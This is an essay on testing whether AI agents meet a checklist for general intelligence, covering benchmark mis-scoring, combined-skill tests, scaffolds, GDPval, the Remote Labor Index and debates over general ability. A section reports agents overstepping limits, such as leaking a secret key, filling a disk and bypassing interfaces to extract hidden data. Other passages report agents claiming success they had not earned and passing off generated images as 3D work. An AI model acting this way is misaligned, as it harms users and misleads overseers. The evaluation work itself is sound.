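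Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, used two AI judges and two groups of people to review 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% range 10.4% to 22.0%). The rate was 17.5% for OSWorld and 21.7% for WebArena. For most of the wrong verdicts, the agent had completed the task in a way that the scoring program didn't recognise. For others, the task was impossible, such as one that asked for the battery percentage of a simulated computer that had no battery.

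If 10.7% of recorded failures were actually successes, which was the average in this audit, an agent that scored 60% should have scored about 64%. But Dong and colleagues audited only failures. Wrongly recorded passes, like those of the do-nothing agent, would lower the correct score.

Newer benchmarks are built more carefully. XLANG Lab had two people complete each OSWorld 2.0 task and searched for ways to earn credit without doing the work. Anyone writing a checklist can copy the easiest precaution in an afternoon by running an agent that does nothing and checking its score.

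### Is staying within instructions part of the ability?

An agent can get the right result and still do something its user would not have agreed to. In OSWorld 2.0, one agent was told to upload a project to a shared site and did so without removing a secret access key from one of the files. Another found that the computer had 398 MB of disk space left and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, which filled the disk.

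Those look like carelessness. XLANG Lab also found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 went around the visible interface in about a third of their 216 runs, and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%. Whether that is misconduct depends on what the user allowed. Some scaffolds provide a command line so that the agent can skip the clicking, but going around the interface is objectionable if it was there to restrict access to data such as payroll records.

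The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that it found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2 Astra.

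One view is that an agent like that should not fail the execution item, because obedience is a safety property separate from the ability to act. A checklist that failed it would understate its ability, and the error would be largest for very capable systems that ignore their limits. There is also a statistical reason to keep the two separate. Rabanser and colleagues measure rule violations but leave them out of their overall reliability score, because an average would obscure the danger of a system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

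The other view is that the limits are part of the task. If someone asks an agent to pay an invoice from the travel budget and it takes the money from the salaries account, it has failed. Tau-bench is designed along these lines, since its policy determines the right outcome, but its scoring enforces only some of the rules. Yao and colleagues admit that an agent could still pass if it processed a return without asking the customer to confirm, which the policy forbids. When they removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its score on the shop tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its successes there seem to have needed common sense more than the rules. On the airline tasks, where the rules are odder, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

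It also matters why the agent overstepped, which a count of violations can't show. An agent that didn't notice a limit, or forgot it after 200 steps, lacks an ability that execution requires, while one that understood the limit and crossed it has the ability and is dangerous.

It is probably best to record, for every run, whether the agent got the outcome and whether it stayed within its limits. The first result is the relevant one for the milestone claim, which is about ability. Someone deciding whether to give an agent the company's logins should count only the runs that pass on both.

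### Marking the item

As with coding, the entry should name the benchmark, release and scaffold, and say whether the agent could run commands or only click. A tester who wants better evidence than the public scores can run a private test:

1. Choose about 50 jobs in copies of the office's own software. Include programs that the agent is unlikely to have practised on, requests that it should refuse, and jobs where the instructions change midway. (ARC-AGI-3 tests adaptation to unfamiliar environments more directly, but with puzzles, not office software.)
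2. Have a person complete every job, and run an agent that does nothing. Fix or drop any job that the person can't do, and change the scoring of any that the idle agent passes.
3. Write down what the agent may and may not do.
4. Run each job eight times from the same starting point, and give full credit only. Check the records that should have stayed the same as well as the ones that should have changed.
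5. Read the log of each run for actions outside the limits.

The item passes if the share of jobs that succeed all eight times reaches the mark and the agent never seriously exceeds its limits. It half-passes if only the average success rate reaches the mark, or if the agent gets the required results but seriously exceeds its limits. It is unmeasured if the only score gives partial credit, or if nobody has checked the scoring. If 400 independent runs contain no violation, the true violation rate could still be nearly 1%, and eight runs of the same job provide less evidence than runs of eight different jobs.

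With a pass mark of 80%, short desktop tasks get a half-pass as of November 2026 because Opus 4.8 scored 83.5%. Work in web applications falls short at 62.3%, though those tasks were chosen to be difficult. Agents with full-credit scores completed about a fifth of the long desktop jobs, well short of people, who completed all of them. GPT-6 Astra's full-credit performance on these jobs is unmeasured, since the number it finished can't be determined from its partial-credit score of 72.6%.

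## Testing the abilities together and on whole jobs

An agent that passes separate tests of coding, search and execution may still fail the phone-plan job, which needs all three. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time at each ability and the job uses each one once. How often it finishes the job depends on whether its failures fall on the same jobs:

- If they always coincide, it fails 10% of jobs and finishes 90%.
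- If they never coincide, it fails 30% and finishes 70%.
- If they are independent, it finishes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

Separate scores can't narrow that range. Success also falls when a job needs the same abilities more than once. If the checkout page shows an unexpected set-up fee, the agent has to search again, rerun the script and go back to the order. If it uses each ability twice, with a 90% chance of success each time and independent failures, it finishes 53% of jobs (0.9^6).

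All of this assumes that the agent knows which ability it needs. When each ability is tested separately, the tester has already made that choice. An agent working on SWE-bench, for example, knows that it has to repair code. If the agent also had to choose the ability at each of the six steps, and chose correctly 95% of the time, it would finish about 39% of jobs.

Agents can do better than this if they notice and fix their mistakes, but only a test of whole jobs can show how often they fix them.

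Passes on separate tests may also come from different systems. CocoaBench's *Towards General Agent with Compositional Cognitive Abilities* (2025) points out that some strong results on SWE-bench came from fixed workflows, in which a developer laid out the stages of a repair and the model only filled in each one. Such a workflow is a sensible way to repair software, but its results are weak evidence that the model could plan a job on its own or cope if a repair unexpectedly required reading a spreadsheet.

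### Combining abilities: CocoaBench

The same team built CocoaBench (2026) to test directly how well agents combine abilities, and released its first full version in April. It has 153 tasks in areas such as business, travel and science, and 98% of them need at least two of vision, search and coding. The agent gets an instruction and links to any files, but no guidance on which tools to use. The task writers set up 17 websites for the benchmark and contributed material of their own, including a collection of Costco receipts.

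A program checks only the agent's final answer, which makes scoring easy and repeatable but tests execution only indirectly. In one shopping task, the answer is the final price, which an agent is unlikely to get right without operating the shop's website correctly. But an agent that found the right price and also left three unwanted items in the basket would pass.

The best score was 45.1%, which GPT-5.4 reached in two different scaffolds. With 153 tasks, the margin of error is about eight points either way. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4, so its score is out of date as a measure of what agents can do. The ways in which agents failed are more likely to be still relevant, and *COCOABENCH* includes several worked examples:

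- An agent had to fit four sessions into a timetable that suited everyone, or report that this was impossible. The participants' requirements conflicted, so it was impossible, but the agent submitted a timetable that broke at least one of them.
- Another had to find the month with the highest profit margin and the year with the most volatile margins. It worked out both and submitted only the month.
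- A third had to count citations in the main body of a thesis. It searched the whole document and included one from an appendix.
- A fourth calculated a year's average petrol price as $4.217 when the answer was $4.216, because it had rounded along the way.

In each case the agent could do the searching or the coding, but lost track of what the task had asked for while doing it. The petrol example also shows how strict the scoring is, since few people would reject a report because of a difference of a tenth of a cent.

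The team used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort 712 failures into errors in reasoning and planning, tool use, and reading images. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the six models under study, so the exact share of each type deserves some caution. Compared with GPT-5.4, the weaker Kimi K2.5 more often repeated the same call without making progress and more often failed to follow early instructions about how to format its answer.

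The more successful models also did more of their work in code. In the team's own scaffold, coding made up about 64% of tool calls for GPT-5.4 and 63% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two highest scorers, compared with 26% for Kimi K2.5 and 31% for Qwen3.5, the two lowest. The strong models collected information in the browser and then processed it with a program, while the weak ones tried to do both in the browser. Six models are too few to show that coding caused the success, and "coding" here includes simply opening or saving a file.

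### Choosing among tools: General AgentBench

An agent can fail a job before it has used any ability, by picking the wrong tool. To measure this, Li and colleagues ran each of 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks in two ways. In the first, the agent had only the tools its benchmark normally supplies. In the second, it had the tools from all the benchmarks, along with a combined set of instructions, and had to work out which were relevant. The wrong tools still worked, so an agent with a research question could call a coding tool and get a valid but useless result.

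All ten models did worse on average with the full set. GPT-5 lost much more than Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the percentages below show:

| Tasks from | GPT-5: relevant tools | GPT-5: all tools | Sonnet 4.5: relevant tools | Sonnet 4.5: all tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (search) | 45.0 | 27.4 | 16.2 | 23.1 |
| WebVoyager (search) | 76.4 | 61.5 | 45.0 | 56.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 40.0 | 36.0 | 55.0 | 54.0 |
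| Terminal-Bench (coding) | 48.8 | 41.3 | 45.6 | 45.0 |
| MathHay (mathematics in long documents) | 64.0 | 64.0 | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| Tau2-bench (customer service) | 60.0 | 32.0 | 49.0 | 48.0 |
| MCP-Bench (using many tools) | 95.9 | 59.1 | 96.1 | 72.9 |
| Published average | 60.9 | 47.1 | 48.4 | 45.0 |

The published averages aren't plain means of the seven scores. When the agents had to choose for themselves, GPT-5's plain mean fell from 61.4 to 45.9, while Claude's fell only from 48.4 to 48.0. Claude finished ahead on that calculation, which would explain why Li and colleagues call it the strongest overall even though their average puts GPT-5 first. Under either method, GPT-5 lost most or all of its lead over Claude.

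Claude's search scores rose because some of the extra tools were better than its usual ones. One task required details of a model on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. With only web search, the agent needed six rounds and found little more than a one-line description. With all the tools available, it found a tool that searches Hugging Face directly and another that returns a model's full record. Extra tools can therefore help or hurt performance, depending on the model.

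The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from choosing badly and how much from having more to read before starting. It also used models from 2025, and current ones are better, so the size of the drop may have changed. Most of the tasks still came from benchmarks built around one kind of work, so the experiment tested choosing more than combining, and an agent could do well on it and badly on CocoaBench.

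### From a policy to a program

Ivanov and colleagues found a subtler failure in their business-software experiment, where an agent did well on easy scenarios but badly on hard ones. They argue that existing benchmarks would have missed it. SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench require difficult code but little business judgement. Tau-bench includes a policy to follow, but its database is much simpler than real business software.

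In their account, an agent doing such a job has to understand the request, inspect the records, decide what the company should do, and turn that decision into code. The agent that looked for American vendors by searching their names for words like "Northern" understood the request, but its code didn't carry it out.

Under the agent's rule, a hypothetical Canadian firm called Northern Components would pass and a hypothetical Ohio firm called Baker & Sons would not. The code ran without an error, and the software would accept any order it placed with Northern Components, because the order would be correctly filled in. The agent would pass a coding test that checked whether the program ran and a test of understanding that asked it to explain the policy, because its mistake was in translating the policy into code.

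Other failures came at different points. In a holiday-planning task, the agent ignored a rule that days off had to be consecutive. In some purchasing tasks, it looked up the required profit margin correctly but left it out of its plan. GPT-5's business plans were at least as good as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but it scored lower overall because it made more mistakes in the commands it sent to the software. Its overall score is therefore a misleading measure of its planning.

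These models date from 2025, and 20 scenarios are too few to estimate a success rate for anything.

The agent almost always reported success, and other research suggests that agents struggle to recognise good work. When Li and colleagues let agents try a task four times instead of once, the chance that at least one attempt was right rose by about half on average, but the agents often couldn't tell which one it was. Using GPT-5 as an outside judge generally didn't help, because it was usually worse at judging the attempts than the models that had made them.

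### Separating the model from the scaffold

CocoaBench also shows how much a joint score depends on the scaffold, because its team ran two models in several scaffolds each. One was a deliberately plain scaffold of their own, and another was OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that runs on a personal computer:

| Model | Plain scaffold | OpenClaw | Developer's own coding scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
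| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | 45.1% | 45.1% (Codex) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | 34.0% | 25.5% (Claude Code) |

GPT-5.4 led Claude by 21 points in the plain scaffold, by 11 in OpenClaw, and by 20 when each model ran in its own developer's product. Moving from the plain scaffold to OpenClaw added 8.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 18.3 for Claude. The effect of the model therefore depends on the scaffold, and vice versa. GPT-5.4's gain amounts to 13 tasks and could partly be luck, but Claude's is too large for that.

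The largest study of the question is *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026). They ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web use, science and customer service, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. On a benchmark of tasks on live websites, Claude models did better with one browsing scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with another. Two combinations of model and scaffold scored within two points of each other but cost $171 and $1,577 to run.

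Kapoor and colleagues also used two benchmarks to compare specialised scaffolds with a general one that had the same tools and instructions for every job. The specialised scaffolds won 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific results and 11 of 12 on software repair. This seems to conflict with CocoaBench, where Codex and Claude Code worked well outside coding, and with OpenHands-Versa, which used a few general tools and matched specialist systems.

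The most likely explanation is that the general scaffolds weren't equally good. Kapoor and colleagues built theirs from a standard research toolkit, while Codex and Claude Code are commercial products that companies have worked hard to improve. A coding scaffold also already has most of what a general agent needs: a terminal, files and a loop for fixing errors. So using a general scaffold doesn't have to reduce accuracy much, but using a simple one might. The models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are from 2025, and newer models may depend less on a specialised scaffold.

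Results for later models still vary with the scaffold. Yutori's *WeaveBench Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 41.2% in Claude Code and 35.1% in OpenClaw. GPT-5.5's scores varied less, from 31.6% to 35.1% across three scaffolds. On CocoaBench, by contrast with Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code.

Kapoor and colleagues also had a model read the records of about 1,600 runs. On two of the three benchmarks examined, agents made at least one failed tool call in almost every run, even when they succeeded. Agents that fixed a mistake midway were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed as those that didn't. Agents that checked their results, for example by writing a test or comparing sources, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. Part of that difference may be because easier tasks leave more time for checking, but the result fits with what went wrong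 in the business software.

Better checking helped more than longer reasoning. In 21 of 36 comparisons, setting a model to reason for longer left its accuracy the same or lower.

One configuration has to pass every test on the checklist. If a model passes the coding test in Codex, the search test in a research product and the execution test in a desktop scaffold, there may be no single agent that can do all three.

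### Office documents: GDPval

Two other benchmarks use work that professionals were paid to do, so they are more relevant to definitions of general AI that mention economic value.

In OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, covering 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. In one task, a concierge at a golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and some screenshots into a well-designed PDF that shows colleagues how to book guest houses. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the occupation compared the AI's version with a professional's, without knowing which was which, and said which they preferred.

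The score is the share of comparisons that the AI won or tied. In the first results, GPT-4o scored 13.7%, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, a repost of a TechCrunch report. The *GDPval* poster for the 2026 ICLR conference reports that the best model had reached roughly 74%.

OpenAI treats 50% as parity with the experts, which is a little generous because the score counts ties as wins. If an AI were exactly as good as the professionals and graders called 20% of the pairs a tie, it would win 40%, lose 40% and score 60%. Still, the top model lost only about 26% of the time, so it won more often than it lost unless nearly half of the comparisons were ties.

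An expert can also prefer a report that contains a mistake if the other one is worse, so the preferred report may not be ready to use. Failing to follow instructions was the most common fault overall, and Gemini and Grok often left out a file the task asked for or delivered it in the wrong format. GPT-5 followed instructions better but lost more on formatting. Better prompting and scaffolding raised its win rate by five points.

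Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 reached parity with professionals on GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. It concludes that the benchmark misses something. That doesn't necessarily follow, because companies can take years to change how they work even when a technology is ready. But the tasks themselves are a more direct reason to expect a gap between scores and economic effects. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, observe that they are well defined and mostly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job from end to end.

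The concierge task illustrates this. Somebody had already decided that the club needed a guide, written down the steps and taken the screenshots. At work, finding out who knows the steps may be most of the job. GDPval therefore tests the last stage of office work, which the agent's user would otherwise do after searching and asking around.

Agents have also become quicker at these tasks. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 rounds per GDPval task, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 5. Fewer rounds should reduce the cost of a task and the chance of a mistake, but they don't show that the finished document is better.

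### Freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, made by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, is more demanding. Its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork, and half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. They include architecture, product design, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark leaves out physical work, long-term projects and anything that requires talking to the client.

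Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's. The project counts as automated if a majority decide that the AI met the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept its work. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but this figure doesn't show how well they would agree on a borderline case. Nearly every project failed in the early results, and two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time.

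When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. In July 2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave the following results:

| System | Share of projects automated |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5's score. Scale Labs doesn't publish margins of error, but with 240 projects, Fable 5's is about 4.6 points either way, so the sixfold rise is far too large to be due to chance.

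Better models explain only part of the improvement. At launch, agents had up to $30 of computing per project. In July, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had $50, and Fable 5 had $150 because it costs more to run. Agents could also work for up to 24 hours with more than 30 professional programs, using a version of Codex or Claude Code that could see the screen and click on it. A second agent reviewed the work by opening the files as a client would, and sent it back for changes until it approved the work or the budget ran out.

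The Center for AI Safety added the critic because agents were too optimistic about their own work. It says the critic improves results but gives no figure. Testing with a strong scaffold is reasonable, since a buyer should care about the best available system. But changes in these scores over time partly reflect how much help the tester gave. A typical project in the set was worth $200, so spending up to $150 on attempts that mostly fail is not yet good value.

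The failures are a good test of the claim that coding, search and execution are sufficient. These abilities let an agent with a terminal, a browser and desktop software attempt a ring design or an animated advertisement. Fable 5 produced a ring that looked much better than earlier attempts, but up close the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded, and a client would not have accepted it. In the benchmark's first results, 45.6% of failed projects were poor work and 35.7% were incomplete. The checklist could count incomplete work as a failure of execution, but none of its items covers poor taste.

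GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both measure how often the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, but the best scores are roughly 74% and 15.8%. Most of the difference is probably due to the kinds of work tested. GDPval mainly covers the documents and spreadsheets that office workers produce, while many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects need 3D models, video or sound, and several files that have to match. Weaker models don't explain the difference, since GDPval's 74% was already public when Fable 5 was tested on the freelance projects. Neither figure alone is the share of all work that AI can do, because each depends on the type of work tested.

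How long a project takes a person only partly predicts whether agents can finish it. On OSWorld 2.0, agents finished none of the desktop tasks that take people the longest. But on the freelance projects, agents' success didn't fall as the human working time rose. They couldn't do some short jobs, such as transcribing a piece of music, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours.

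Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge. They adjusted it until its grades matched human grades for four earlier systems, which had automated 3.3% of the projects between them. When they tried it on newer systems, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%.

One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. A client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. The agent's picture looked good, but an image generator had made it, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the model, which is the sort of task agents are still bad at. The judge ranked the systems in nearly the right order, so it may be useful for comparing agents, but a list-maker can't use it to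 determine whether an agent has reached a pass mark.

Newer models score higher on other tests of professional work. Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 43.5% on Mercor's own benchmark. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 tasks from 55 industries, and its leaders are among the strongest models of late 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of the tasks, Kimi 3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 each passed 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. Only four tasks separate first from last, which is too few to rank these models reliably. Gemini's average score on the tasks was 77.4%, which suggests that agents often get most of a job right but miss something it required.

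### Adding a joint test

A checklist should have a fourth line for whole jobs. Public benchmarks can supply a rough score for it, but they can't show whether a failure came from a weak ability or from combining them badly. A private test can:

1. Choose about 50 real jobs that need at least two of the abilities. Describe the result wanted and leave out any hint about tools.
2. Divide each job into its search, coding and execution parts. Run every part separately, giving the agent the correct results of the earlier ones.
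3. Run each job from start to finish with the same model, scaffold and budget. Give full credit only, and have a person open the files.
4. Pick out the jobs whose parts all succeeded separately, and count how many failed as a whole.

If that last number is large, the agent has trouble combining abilities, and improving any one of them won't fix that. If it is small, the list-maker can concentrate on the weakest ability. Unlike the arithmetic at the start of this section, this method doesn't assume that failures are independent. Some jobs will fail the second time by chance, so it is worth running both versions more than once.

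An agent passes this item if the share of whole jobs it completes successfully reaches the mark, using the same scaffold that passed the other three items. If the mark is human level, I would give a half-pass, as of November 2026, for producing a self-contained office document from a full brief. Experts rated the best model's documents equal to or better than human work about three times out of four, but OpenAI both made the test and sells some of the models, and much of the job was already done in the brief. The success rate on freelance projects was far below human level, at 15.8% in July, though models released since then may have narrowed the gap. Jobs that start with a vague request and require the agent to ask people questions are unmeasured, because GDPval supplies the brief and the Remote Labor Index leaves out clients.

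## What a completed list shows about general intelligence

Suppose an agent passes all four items in one scaffold, with an outside tester and pass marks that the list-maker wrote down beforehand. An observer's confidence that it is a general AI should then depend on how confident she was before the test and on how often general and non-general systems each pass, as in the first section's example.

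If 100 of 1,000 AI systems are general, an evaluator starts out 10% confident that any one of them is general. If general systems pass the checklist 95% of the time and other systems pass it 20% of the time, 95 general systems and 180 others will pass. General systems make up 95 of those 275, so a pass raises the evaluator's confidence to about 35%.

If developers train for the tests and 80% of the others pass, her confidence rises only to about 12%.

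A fail should change her mind more than a pass. In the first case, five general systems and 720 others fail, so an agent that fails has less than a 1% chance of being general. In the second case, the chance is under 3%. The checklist is therefore better at ruling systems out than at confirming them, provided that a general system would pass nearly every time.

The same arithmetic shows how much it matters whether the passes in coding, search and execution are independent. Suppose 20% of non-general systems pass each test. If the passes are independent, fewer than 1% of non-general systems pass all three, and an agent that does so is about 92% likely to be general. If coding skill produces all three passes, that likelihood stays at 35%.

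### Why scores rise together

Researchers can test whether benchmarks have a common factor by making a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then look for the weighted total of the scores that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. If that total accounts for most of the difference, the benchmarks have a common factor.

Five such analyses appear in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), and part of *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

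| Study | Data | Variation that one factor explains |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79.4% |

The percentages are high, but they aren't strictly comparable, because the methods differ and a small set of similar benchmarks tends to give a higher figure. With 12 unrelated benchmarks and a sample the size of Zhu's, one factor would rarely explain more than 15% of the variation in scores. In people, a general factor usually explains 40 to 50% of the variation in test scores, according to Ilić and Gignac.

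Zhu's analysis is the most relevant to the checklist because it includes GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and two versions of tau-bench. These four benchmarks didn't form a separate group. When Zhu held out each one in turn, a simple average of the other 11 benchmarks predicted about 77% of the variation in its scores. If this reflects a real general ability, a pass in coding or execution is also evidence about untested abilities.

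But scores can also rise together because models improve over time. Among children aged three to twelve, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Likewise, a 2026 model beats a 2023 model at nearly everything. Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for release date cut the factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. Because the analysis covered only 96 configurations, the true reduction could be anything from zero to about a third of the total.

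Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and they rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. The deep world resembles the 20% case at the start of this section. The contingent world is closer to the 80% case, because a system could pass every item without being good at much that its developer hadn't worked on.

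Epoch AI found weak evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker factor, which was only borderline significant. Models at one end were good at agent tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five most extreme were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and the gains evidently had not carried over fully to mathematics.

A common factor can also exist without any single ability behind it. Krakauer says psychologists have argued about this for a century. On one view, each test draws on many small skills, and two tests correlate because their skills overlap. He also reports that the factor explained 64% of the variation after reasoning models arrived in late 2024, compared with 92% a year earlier. But the later figure comes from four models, which he accepts are too few to confirm that the factor weakened.

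Related tests don't always share a common factor. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a median correlation of only 0.22 between benchmarks of safe behaviour in agents, and no reliable common factor, so an agent that passes one benchmark may well fail another. But *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) reports that models' rankings on 12 tests of physical understanding closely followed their rankings on nine more general tests, so the common factor extends beyond office work.

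Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence, partly because their benchmarks were so similar. That caution seems right. A model's score on one benchmark is a good guide to how it will rank on another, but even the top-ranked model can be far below human level.

### An agent that can extend itself

Correlations describe what models can already do. A separate argument is that coding and search let an agent gain abilities it lacks, by writing a tool or finding one.

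ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on unfamiliar games, describes an example in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In one maze game with guards, Astra could run its own code, and it began by writing a program to find its way around. It then wrote programs to handle combat, model the guards' patrols, and check its predictions against what it saw. Nobody had given it those tools or told it the rules. The last program is the most encouraging, because the purchasing agent in Odoo went wrong by never checking whether its shortcut worked.

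Investors have taken this idea furthest. *2026*, an essay published in January by the venture capital firm Sequoia, defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and declares that it has arrived. In its main example, an agent looks for someone to hire. Job titles turn out to be uninformative, so the agent looks for people who give good conference talks, checks which are active on social media, and after 31 minutes produces one name and a draft email. Sequoia says it has no authority to define AGI technically. The essay shows what one investor believes but doesn't report how often such a search finds the right person.

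Self-extension works best when a program can supply the missing ability. An agent that can't play chess can download a chess engine and beat any human player, but no download will teach it to judge whether a ring is well made, which is roughly what the agents in the Remote Labor Index needed. The agent with the chess engine also hasn't learned anything about chess, and if someone changed the rules, it would have to find or write another engine. That may not matter to an employer, but it does to people who think learning is what makes an intelligence general.

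### Judging by behaviour

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a comment in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence. They sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Johnson's article for the University of California San Diego. The first is roughly passing the Turing test, the second includes expert problem-solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think current models have reached the first two tiers, and that hardly any humans reach the third.

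Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes an argument for judging intelligence in machines as we judge it in other people: "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving". On this view, no single test settles the matter, but evidence accumulates.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in the comments on Daily Nous that good output doesn't guarantee intelligence. His example was a table that lists a reply to every possible message. It could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Defenders of behavioural tests usually answer that such a table would be larger than the universe. Maudlin accepted this but said it misses the point.

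His second argument is more useful to someone with a checklist. A shopper can identify fruit at a glance, but she should look harder if she knows that people have been making convincing fakes. Similarly, we know a lot about how people come to give good answers, and we know that AI developers build systems to do well on tests. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, hardly any human without general intelligence could pass a professional exam, so a pass is strong evidence that a person has it. The chance that an AI without general intelligence would pass could be 20% or 80%. It is reasonable to judge people and machines by the same behaviour, even though it needn't be equally good evidence for both.

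A defender of the *Nature* article could reply that models now do well on many tests at once, including new ones, and that faking success on all of them would be about as hard as being intelligent. This reply is more convincing the less predictable the tests are, and it is weak for public benchmarks that developers have had months to prepare for.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, objects that the *Nature* article treats "general intelligence" and "Artificial General Intelligence" as the same. A person of average ability has general intelligence but doesn't outperform humans at most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's definition of AGI requires. Someone could therefore accept the article's conclusion and still think that AGI in OpenAI's sense is a long way off.

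### Two old warnings

In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973), Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, complained that psychologists discovered one phenomenon after another and turned each into an either-or question, such as whether people search their memories item by item or all at once. Many of the experiments were excellent, but he doubted that the answers would ever add up to a theory of the mind.

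A checklist has a similar weakness. Passing coding, search and execution separately doesn't explain how an agent decides what to do, and the previous section showed how an agent can pass the parts of a job and fail the whole. Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015) recounts that one of Newell's remedies was to build a single program that could perform many different tasks. He spent much of the rest of his life on one, called SOAR. The rule that one agent must pass every item, including whole jobs, follows the same advice.

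Newell hoped that such a program would also explain how the mind works. Today's models are single programs that do many tasks, but their builders can't explain how they work. Johnson quotes Bergen, one of the *Nature* authors, as saying that "we do not understand why we were successful". This limits what a completed list can show, because an observer who doesn't know how an agent passed has little basis for predicting where it will fail.

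Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, gave the other warning. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) takes up the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's argument that AI researchers kept treating an early success as the first step toward a machine that thinks, as if the remaining steps would be more of the same. An early success doesn't show that more of the same will get there, just as climbing a hill doesn't show that you can reach the sky by climbing further.

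Rising scores on short desktop tasks don't help to distinguish between the view that general AI will arrive soon and the view that progress will stall at long or unfamiliar work, because people who hold either view would have predicted them. Results on long or unfamiliar tasks would be more informative, because the two views predict different outcomes there.

Critics of AI have made poor predictions too. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong, which robots have since played. Dreyfus was right that a first success doesn't guarantee final success, but that doesn't show that any particular later step is impossible.

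### Having a skill and acquiring one

Two bookkeepers might get the same score on a test of new payroll software even if one learned the program in an afternoon and the other practised for two years. The test shows that both can use it, but an employer who plans to change the software every year should hire the first.

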